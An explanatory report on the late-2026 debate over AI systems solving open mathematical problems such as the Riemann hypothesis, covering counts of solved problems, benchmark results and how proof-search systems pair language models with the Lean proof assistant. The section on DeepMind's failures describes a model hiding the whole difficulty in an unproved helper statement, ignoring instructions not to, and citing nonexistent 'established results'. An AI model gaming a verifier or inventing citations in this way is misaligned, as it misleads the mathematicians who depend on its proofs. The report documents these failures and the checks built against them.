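# The debate of December 2026 over what AI is doing to mathematics and proof checking

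## What happened to mathematics in 2026, and who is arguing about it?

In 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has yet answered. Many had been open for decades, and one, the Riemann hypothesis, since 1859. Most of the results came from the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Between 30 November and 5 December, ten to fifteen days after the Riemann proof was announced, a series of essays and articles and one radio programme discussed what this leaves for human mathematicians.

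### A conjecture, a counterexample and a proof

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but not for n = 40. A prime is a whole number above 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself, and the formula's first four values are 41, 43, 47 and 53. Someone who checked only the first forty values might come to believe that the formula always gives a prime. Such a belief is a conjecture, a statement that mathematicians expect to be true but have not proved. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A case like this is called a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove a conjecture, however many earlier cases fit it.

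A more modest claim about the same formula, that its value is always odd, can be proved. The sum n² + n equals n × (n + 1). One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so their product is even, and adding 41 makes it odd. This proof covers every n, including numbers so large that nobody will ever try them.

Mathematicians usually write proofs like this one, in ordinary prose meant to convince other mathematicians. David Hilbert gave a much stricter definition of proof about a hundred years ago, as Stepan Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026), an essay for the website Proofs and Prompts. Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier statements in the sequence. A proof assistant is software in which a person or an AI system writes a proof in this form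 as computer code, and the software checks every step. Most of the AI proofs of 2026 use Lean, a proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013.

### From a school contest to the Riemann hypothesis

The main events, in order:

- July 2025: Several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which is a gold-medal score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* dates the tipping point to that summer, while noting that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers.
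- January 2026: By the turn of the year models had begun to solve problems from the long list that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. These were minor ones, and the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) ranked AI at that point above students and below professors.
- May: An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians had believed for 80 years that the number can grow only barely faster than n.
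- July: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, with a counterexample short enough for a tweet. The conjecture said that if a map built from polynomials passes a certain calculus test (its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), then another polynomial map can undo it.
- August: OpenAI published ten new machine-checked results from its latest model.
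- 8 September: OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down.
- 6 October: OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written papers at once, on 372 open problems and groups of related problems.
- 20 November: Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

On 23 November Anthropic, and later that day OpenAI, released proofs of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains it as a statement about two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. The determinant can be computed with relatively few additions and multiplications, but for the permanent, a closely related quantity, the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Computer scientists had regarded the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the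 central open question of their field. A day later OpenAI settled how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers must grow with their size, a question that had been open since 1969.

Hardly anyone had planned for this. Early in the year, nobody Quanta's reporter interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians. In July Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, said in his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices." Howlett, in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, describes a packed ballroom in which many felt completely lost. Yet in August an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), still called the models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic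 mathematicians." The Navier–Stokes proof came out the following month. On 19 November a dinner companion asked Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. He advised against being sure, and *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that he woke the next morning to news of such a proof.

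Many now call these events "the Mathocalypse", after the title of a blog post Aaronson published on 7 October, the day after OpenAI's mass release. One of the new papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, and their nine-year-old son was now taunting her that a robot had "cooked" her. Despite the post's title, Aaronson (2026) called the release "surely one of the biggest days in mathematical history". Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but she could also imagine a future that would be heavenly for people with creative ideas. In an update two days later, Aaronson dismissed as untenable the view that nobody should use AI on mathematicians' open problems, arguing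 that these problems are there for anyone to try.

### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as one counts upwards. They make up a quarter of the numbers up to 100 (25 primes) but less than 8 per cent of the numbers up to a million (78,498 primes). No simple pattern governs where the next prime falls, but mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below x with a smooth formula, the logarithmic integral li(x). For a million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 too high.

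The Riemann hypothesis says that this estimate never strays far. Write π(x) for the true number of primes up to x. The hypothesis is then equivalent to the claim that for every x from 2,657 upwards,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π,

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. At a million the permitted error is about 550, so the actual error of 130 fits comfortably. In rough terms, the primes may deviate from their expected number by about the square root of x, and no more. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives a longer account without formulas.

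Bernhard Riemann, the German mathematician who proposed the hypothesis, stated it in terms of the zeta function. This function begins as the endless sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers s, which can be pictured as points on a plane. The function equals zero at some of these points. Apart from a well-understood family of zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero lies inside a vertical strip of width 1, and Riemann thought it very probable that they all lie exactly on the strip's centre line. Each zero adds a ripple to the error in the estimate for the primes, and a zero to the right of the centre line would add a larger one. If they are all on the line, the error is as small as it can be.

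Riemann dropped the search for a proof after what he called "some fleeting vain attempts". Computers later checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found all of them on the line. That is much more evidence than forty primes from n² + n + 41, but it is the same kind of evidence, and it could not rule out a zero off the line further up. Some time before November, an AI proof had shown that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line, whereas the width of the strip alone guarantees only 1/2. Alpöge's proof shows that the distance is always 0, and it does the same for a wider family of related functions, a result known as the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

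Few mathematicians had expected any other answer. For a century they had been proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and these theorems now hold without the "if". The form of the proof startled people: a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which two organisations behind Lean and its library endorsed the next day. The timing also drew attention. Alpöge says he found the proof late on a Sunday night and then asked Anthropic's chief executive about his "ability to announce"; the note went up one day after the company's stock market debut, as Golden (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*.

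### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution to each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Accounts differ on how many more AI has now solved.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must keep doing so, or whether the equations can produce a "blow-up", a point where some quantity such as the speed becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the solution to mathematicians at OpenAI. Howlett wrote the same week that mathematicians had used "an opaque combination" of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Other accounts date a solution to November and name different solvers.

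On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof of blow-up, together with a version in Lean. The same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released blow-up proofs for several other fluid equations, including, as Tao (2026) noted, the three-dimensional Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, relates that Alpöge and Buckmaster had published in a hurry, and that Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after it heard about their work.

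Both September results let an outside force act on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording permits this for a proof of blow-up, so OpenAI solved the problem as worded. But many people had understood the question to be about a fluid with no outside force acting on it, and Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the allowance a controversial loophole. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the stronger statement that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even with no outside force.

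Yang–Mills is best treated as open. The problem asks for a rigorous mathematical foundation for the kind of theory physicists use to describe elementary particles, and for a proof that the lightest particle in such a theory has a mass above zero. The web page for a broadcast by the San Francisco radio station KQED lists it among three problems that AI "has purported to solve", but no announcement supports that. The mathematician Christina Pagel, reviewing the year one day before the broadcast, counted two Millennium problems, Riemann and Navier–Stokes. In September, OpenAI had its model try every open Millennium problem and reported a result only for Navier–Stokes.

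### The people in the debate

The week opened on 30 November with Pagel's essay *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), subtitled "An existential crisis of a post". She argues that the truth of the Riemann hypothesis is almost the least interesting part of the story. The proof very probably contains new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where in the code they are.

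Neil Saunders, a senior lecturer in mathematics at City St George's, University of London, followed on 1 December with a bleaker piece in Mapping Ignorance, *AI agents threaten the whole field of mathematics* (2026). An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools and checking its results. Saunders quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who said that the October release had "annihilated my field of research".

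The same day, KQED's public radio programme Forum broadcast *Has AI Changed the Field of Mathematics Forever?*, an hour-long discussion of whether there is still a place for human mathematicians in discovery. Host Alexis Madrigal's guests were Steven Strogatz, a Cornell professor who writes popular books on mathematics, and two graduate students, Henry Bosch of Stanford and Hanna Mularczyk of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mularczyk had helped lead a survey of young mathematicians on what AI is doing to their field.

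Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral fellow at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, writes as someone who does mathematics because he enjoys it. In his 2 December essay, Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), he warns that AI may produce more mathematics while taking away people's reasons to understand it. He tells readers that ChatGPT helped him draft the essay.

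On the web forum LessWrong, a writer using the name djbinder took a more numerical approach in "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a title that borrows Aaronson's coinage. The writer concluded that AI had settled more of the most-discussed open problems in six months than people had in the three decades before. The mathematician Courtney Gibbons wrote an essay for The Conversation, a site for articles by academics, and the magazine Popular Science republished it. The mathematician David Manderscheid and William Benzon, who writes for the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily, also published essays, and The Star ran an article on teaching mathematics.

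Much of the argument is about what a proof is for. A computer check may be enough if a proof only has to establish that a statement is true, but if it has to show people why, the work on the Riemann hypothesis has barely begun. *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution* (Brumfiel, 2026), broadcast on American public radio, had already raised the possibility that nobody will ever understand the proof. People also disagree about how many of the solved problems mattered, and whether AI threatens all of mathematics or only the part that consists of answering sharply stated questions. The remaining disputes are about who deserves credit when a company's model finds a proof, what the company owes to those already working on the problem, whether students should still begin doctorates in mathematics, and whether a system that solves problems beyond any professor can also teach beginners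 to solve easy ones.

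## How many open problems has AI solved?

Nobody has a single figure, because the number depends on what counts as a problem and what counts as solved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63 per cent of the 372 problems in its October release (about 234) fully solved, and says it solved special cases of another 27 per cent. But this total gives the same weight to a question that occupied a field for a century and one that a handful of specialists cared about. The other way to count is to take a list of well-known problems and see how many remain unsolved.

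### The hundred most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), posted on 2 December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were solved in the six months before the post. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

The recent wave, as djbinder describes it, consists of problems solved "either by AIs or by humans with heavy AI assistance". This could include both problems a model solved alone and problems a mathematician solved by guiding a model through every stage.

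Thirty-two problems in half a year is an annual rate of 64, or 16 times the record for a single earlier year. The increase over the earlier average is larger. Fewer than 32 of the problems were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is less than one a year, so the new rate is at least 70 times that average.

An older estimate gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) followed up in 2020 on conjectures its researchers had found on Wikipedia in 2014. The time to a proof had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of the conjectures open at any moment would still be open a century later. At that rate, about seven of every hundred open conjectures would be resolved in a decade. The researchers warned that various biases probably distort the figure. One likely bias is that conjectures settled within a year or two rarely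 become famous enough to be listed.

The rate of 64 a year is a poor forecast. At most 68 of the hundred problems are still open, so at that rate all of them would be solved within about 13 months, but they are probably harder than those already solved, since AI companies have had good reason to try the famous problems first. Publication dates also cluster. OpenAI published its October results on a single day, which raises the rate for any six-month window that includes that day.

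The results are also not independent of each other. One October paper deals with Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether a single algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release. A breakthrough can therefore solve several problems at once, and then nothing comparable may follow for a while.

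Solving open problems also reduces the supply of them. djbinder contrasts mathematics, where a theorem stays proved, with the board game Go, where professionals could keep playing each other after the program AlphaGo beat the best human players. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), has compared using good open problems to mining a nonrenewable resource. Mathematicians will pose new problems, but it will take years for papers to mention them as often as the ones now being solved.

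These considerations suggest that progress on this list will slow. Better models make a slowdown less likely, and forecasts made early in 2026 turned out far too low. The figure of 64 is best taken as a description of June to November 2026 only.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

On 19 July 2026, a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. A good undergraduate can verify the counterexample, whereas some of the year's other results take experts weeks to read.

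The conjecture covers polynomial maps such as the one that turns the pair of numbers (x, y) into (u, v), where u = x + y² and v = y. The map that undoes it, which takes (u, v) to (u − v², v), is also built from polynomials.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes a small region. To find it, one works out how fast each output changes with each input. In the example, u changes at rate 1 with x and at rate 2y with y, while v changes at rate 0 with x and at rate 1 with y. The determinant is then

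1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1.

The y has dropped out, so the determinant is the same at every point. A map with a nonzero determinant never flattens a small region, and it can be undone near any given point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone over the whole space.

Alpöge's counterexample is a map of three-dimensional space, with three inputs, three outputs and therefore nine rates of change. When these are combined into the determinant, everything cancels except a nonzero constant, so the map passes the test. But it sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it, just as nobody can tell from x² = 4 whether x was 2 or −2. Ordinary algebra software does the whole calculation in moments.

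Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified the result by the time Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning. He called it a big day. The same map also disproves the conjecture in every dimension above three, because one can add more coordinates and leave them unchanged. It does not settle the two-dimensional case.

Few counterexamples are this easy to check. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* also uses the word "counterexample" for OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May. That conjecture was about how fast the maximum number of unit distances grows as the number of points increases, so no single arrangement of points could refute it. OpenAI's model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove that the number of unit distances in them grows faster than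 the conjecture allows, and checking that result requires following the proof.

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

In the summer of 2026, four days after the Jacobian result, Dmitry Rybin announced that the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture was false, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. A week later, Philip Marathon announced that the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture was also false. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (2026) sorted AI's mathematical advances into two kinds: counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove, and new applications of known techniques.

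When nearly everyone believes a conjecture, nearly everyone who works on it probably tries to prove it, so the search for a counterexample gets too little effort. A model that spends as much time trying to disprove the conjecture as trying to prove it may find a counterexample that people had stopped looking for.

On 12 August, Timothy Gowers, a British Fields medallist, agreed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) that almost all the most famous problems solved by language models up to then had been settled by counterexamples. Besides the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, he had in mind two results that OpenAI had published that month. One was the first known group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that it cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finite sets. The other concerned how many points there can be before a triangle in a single colour becomes unavoidable,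 if every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours. OpenAI's model showed that this number grows faster than exponentially with k. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

But he also found "counterexample" hard to define. He tested the usual definition against Ivan Vinogradov's famous theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that beyond every number there is an odd number that is not such a sum. Vinogradov showed that beyond some number N there are none. Formally, N is a counterexample to the opposite claim, but no mathematician would describe the theorem that way, because all the difficulty lies in proving something about every odd number beyond N.

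The Navier–Stokes result of September raises the same difficulty. A fluid that blows up is a counterexample to the claim that smooth flows stay smooth. But nobody can confirm it by putting numbers into a formula, and the work behind it looks much more like proving a theorem.

The counts made since August do not support the idea that AI relies on counterexamples more than people do, whatever definition one adopts. Among the top 300 problems on djbinder's list, counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results, compared with about a quarter of human results over the past decade.

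The five-point difference means very little, however many results each side had. Even if AI and people had together solved all 300 problems on the list, split in the way that makes the comparison most precise, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly five percentage points. With fewer results, gaps due to chance would be larger. If AI had solved 60 of the problems, 12 of them by counterexample, reclassifying just three proofs as counterexamples would raise its share to the human figure. One can conclude only that the two shares are about the same.

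Leech and colleagues arrived at nearly the same fraction for the October release, classing 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples. The two findings are only partly independent, because djbinder's count also draws on the October results. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 used a cruder method in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026). It searched the summaries for words such as "disprove" and "counterexample" and found them in about 50 of the 372, or 13 per cent. The gap between the two counts illustrates Gowers's point about definitions.

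AI's record looked different in the summer partly because the best-known results up to August were counterexamples. Proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture in the autumn. Gowers had said he expected his remarks to become outdated quickly. Counterexamples are also easier to notice, since a short formula that strangers can check overnight spreads further than a long proof in a specialist field.

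The other half of Schneier's division, that the remaining results apply known techniques in new ways, is harder to test by counting. The October paper that showed that the zeros of the zeta function lie within 3/8 of the centre line gives it some support. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Even so, the result evidently surprised experts. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined that anyone would prove so strong an intermediate result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

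### What a ranking by mentions can miss

Papers mention a problem for many reasons. For example, papers mentioned the Riemann hypothesis every time someone proved a theorem that assumed it. Problems in crowded fields get more mentions than equally deep ones in small fields, and old problems have had longer to accumulate them.

ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance. Language models from several companies compare the problems in pairs, on criteria such as how central each is to its field and how far a solution would reach beyond it, and a statistical model combines the comparisons into a single ranking. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the top 500 among the problems for which the October release offered proofs. That is 18 per cent of the list from one release, compared with djbinder's 32 per cent of a shorter list in half a year, though the two figures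 are not directly comparable. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not an expert consensus, and it is a little awkward that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models judge the importance of problems those companies are trying to solve. Still, AI has solved many problems near the top of two quite different rankings, so the results cannot consist mainly of questions that nobody cared about.

*About FrontierMath* describes a third approach, in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, sorts the open problems in its collection into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. This is closer to what most people mean by importance, but it takes expert time, and opinions in one field are hard to compare with those in another.

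Overlapping problems also complicate any count. Alpöge's proof settled both the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form, so someone who lists them separately would count one proof as two resolutions. Counting only complete solutions can instead understate progress, because it gives no credit for partial results, however difficult. In ProofAtlas's edition of 6 October, 243 of the 500 problems were labelled "Open · subcases solved".

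Famous problems also receive more computing. An October result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ordinary use of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at between $100 and $1,000. But OpenAI says the result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing. A company that wants attention will spend most on the problems that attract the most attention. Tao warns, in a passage quoted by Willison, that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. A high score on the most-discussed problems may therefore overstate how well AI would do on equally hard problems that few people have heard of.

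It is also difficult to say how much AI contributed to each solution. A model may find the whole argument, supply a crucial step in a proof that a person designed, or only write the software for a search. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these happened. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published the prompts, the instructions given to the model, for only ten of the October results. For the other 362, nobody outside the company can check how much a mathematician's hints contributed.

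In his July lecture, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". A list fixed by mentions partly remedies this, since unsolved problems stay on it, but it does not record how many times a company tried each problem or what it spent. OpenAI did disclose in October that it had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so its 372 results amount to a success rate of about 9 per cent, or 6 per cent counting only full solutions.

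### Tests on a fixed set of problems

A fairer way to measure ability is to choose the problems first, give every model the same ones, and publish all the scores. The First Proof project did this in June 2026 with ten research-level problems, its second batch. Thirty mathematicians gathered at Harvard University to grade the answers, according to Johnson's Washington Post article, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*. The four AI systems that took part together earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The best single model got six or seven right, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, so the other three added at most one problem to the total.

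First Proof has the advantage that people read the answers, including the wrong ones. But it has only ten problems, so one verdict changes the score by ten percentage points, and the June round predates the large results from July onwards.

Erdős left enough problems for a much larger test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. These marks are an unreliable count of new solutions. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the surge in AI results, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years earlier and were relabeled only because someone had rediscovered or verified the old solution. A problem has sometimes been marked "open" only because nobody had found the paper that solved it. Language models trained on a lot of text are well placed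 to find such papers, which is useful but different from solving the problem.

Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A solver who takes a loose wording literally may answer an easier question than the one Erdős meant.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, turned part of the collection into a controlled test. Bloom picked 68 of 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, all of them still open in August 2026. Each AI system got $300 of computing per problem and no human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, so the result didn't depend on a grader's opinion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none.

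This design addresses several complaints about announced results, because everyone can see the failures, the cost is the same for all, and no mathematician guides the model. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge one remaining complaint, that a solution may already exist in the literature a model learned from. It can then be hard to judge whether the model repeated that solution, adapted it or found something new.

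The two solutions out of 68 problems in the Erdős test are less at odds than they appear with djbinder's opening claim that the leading AI systems have become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". OpenAI's unreleased model fully solved about 6 per cent of the 4,000 problems it tried for the October release. At that rate, one would expect about four solutions among 68 problems, and there would be nearly a one in four chance of getting two or fewer. The Erdős test was also stricter in one respect, since it required a complete Lean proof for every solution, while more than half of the October results came without one.

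djbinder's count also shows the scale. A company that tries thousands of problems at a few hundred dollars each can fail at more than nine in ten and still publish hundreds of solutions. The low percentages should also be compared with human results. The 68 problems in the Erdős test were included because no mathematician was known to have solved them, even though anyone could have tried for decades.

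## How do AI systems find these proofs?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published most of the workings of one system that searches for proofs. OpenAI has disclosed much less, so any general account of how these systems find proofs is partly inference.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Each of these systems is built around a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing among likely continuations. Imitating human proofs alone does not make the model reliable, because a wrong argument can look much like a right one, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and the training software adjusts the model to make it more likely to produce solutions like the correct ones.

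A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model writes eight solutions and two are right. If a right solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the two right solutions, which are 0.75 above the average, more likely, and the six wrong ones, which are 0.25 below it, less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing, so the training problems have to be neither too easy nor too hard.

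*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture, describes GRPO as one way a model comes to grade its own intermediate steps. In its simplest form, GRPO scores only the final answer. A habit such as rechecking a calculation becomes more common because it leads to right answers more often.

But faulty reasoning can produce a correct final answer, and many research problems require a proof rather than a number. Lean avoids both difficulties because it can check a proof that nobody has seen before. DeepMind used it to train AlphaProof, a specialised system for Lean proofs. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof first learned to imitate the steps of human-written proofs in libraries such as Mathlib, Lean's shared collection of definitions and theorems. DeepMind then used software to translate about a million problems into Lean, in many variants, and AlphaProof practised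 on those. When a step splits a goal into several parts that all need proving, its search starts with the part that looks hardest.

### The loop between model and proof assistant

DeepMind's newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, combines a general language model with Lean. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe four versions of it. All start from a Lean file that contains the statement to prove, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean tolerates "sorry" as a placeholder, so a draft can have gaps and still compile. The simplest version then works as follows:

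1. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, works on the problem in ordinary words and edits the file.
2. Lean compiles the file after every edit. If a step is faulty, Lean returns an error message, and the model uses it to make the next edit.
3. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and a new session starts from that draft.
4. When no "sorry" is left, a separate program confirms that the model has not altered the statement or slipped in extra axioms.

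Several copies of the model do this in parallel without sharing anything, and all of them stop when one finds a proof.

In the most elaborate version, the copies share a pool of drafts and can hand small gaps to AlphaProof. Lean can tell a finished proof from an unfinished one, but not a promising draft from a hopeless one. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven drafts at a time by how clear, plausible and novel they are, and software converts the rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. To pick the next draft to work on, the system gives each of the 64 best a score of

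q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where q is the draft's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the system has already picked it, and V is the total number of picks among the 64. Suppose V is 400. The top-rated draft, picked 39 times already, scores 1 + 4/40 = 1.1. A draft rated 0.6 and picked only four times scores 0.6 + 4/5 = 1.4, so it has priority. The formula keeps the system from spending everything on one early favourite.

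Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with Erdős problem 125. A is the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and B is the set of those that do so in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers, however far one counts.

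In the sample run, the model guessed that they do not and divided the argument into four claims. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained nearly all the difficulty. The model then split that claim into smaller ones, that some powers of 3 lie very close to powers of 4 and that the sums leave a gap near each such place. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

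A small case shows why this works. The fifth power of 3 is 243, and the fourth power of 4 is 256. The largest member of A below 243 is 121, and the largest member of B below 256 is 85. Every sum is therefore either at most 206 or at least 243, so none of the 36 numbers in between can occur. The full proof uses such gaps at larger and larger scales to show that the share falls arbitrarily close to zero.

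DeepMind's team examined a sample of failures and found that the model had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved helper statement that merely reworded the problem. Telling the model not to do this had no effect. In other drafts it relied on "established results" from the literature that did not exist. A busy human reader might have accepted either, but in Lean the gap stays visible as a "sorry".

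### Agents that look for mistakes

The rating models in AlphaProof Nexus only compare drafts. Other systems use agents to look for errors in a draft and fix them, which matters more when the proof is in ordinary prose and no compiler checks it. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) documents such a case. It proves that the number of random rotations needed to scramble an orientation in n-dimensional space grows in proportion to n², when each rotation acts on a randomly chosen pair of the n coordinates.

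The author directed OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, through about three days of searching and writing. Parallel agents worked on limited subproblems, looked for counterexamples to proposed intermediate steps, and audited the argument by trying to find flaws in it. Repairs took another day, and a collaborator then ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. No person had yet rederived every long local argument line by line, and the author did not treat the AI audits as a substitute for that.

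Saunders, in Mapping Ignorance, credits AI agents with the year's progress on hundreds of open problems. The use of agents is documented for AlphaProof Nexus and the Kac proof. In August OpenAI did not disclose whether its model worked alone or in a team with critics. It is reasonable to guess that OpenAI used something similar, but the details of one laboratory's system can't be inferred from another's.

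### Nine of 353, and 44 of 492

DeepMind ran the most elaborate version on all 353 statements of Erdős problems available in one public Lean collection. It solved nine, or 2.5 per cent. The nine statements come from seven numbered problems, because two of the problems have two parts each, and two of the nine are variants of the problems listed in Erdős's collection. But every success is a complete Lean proof, so the rate is more meaningful than an earlier one of 13 out of 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the earlier figure mixed new solutions with old ones that AI had found in the literature.

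The other test used 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44, or 8.9 per cent. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, found only 38 of those proofs in DeepMind's public files, which would make the rate 7.7 per cent. A higher rate than for Erdős problems was to be expected, because DeepMind had told Gemini to select conjectures that were not famous, and most of them had probably received little attention.

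DeepMind reports a cost of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem. Its researchers told Adamczewski that a solved OEIS conjecture cost roughly $10 on average. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* mistakenly applies the first figure to both tests.

Both figures also leave out the failures. DeepMind made 353 attempts to get nine solutions, or about 39 attempts per solution. If each attempt had cost $300, each solution would have cost nearly $12,000. In the later Erdős test by Adamczewski and Bloom, 68 attempts at up to $300 each produced two solutions, so each solution cost at most $10,200. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 of the 492 OEIS conjectures at an average of $10 each. If every one of its 345 failures used up the $50 allowance, the cost per solution, including failures, was about $127.

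Reporting costs only for successes can also hide a system's weaknesses. *h1* (2026) compares a newer prover with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the Erdős problems. On problem 125, all of the newer prover's attempts ran into Lean's time limits, so it had no cost per success and the cost comparison omitted the problem.

### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a proof that a basic problem about lattices is hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI selected problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade.

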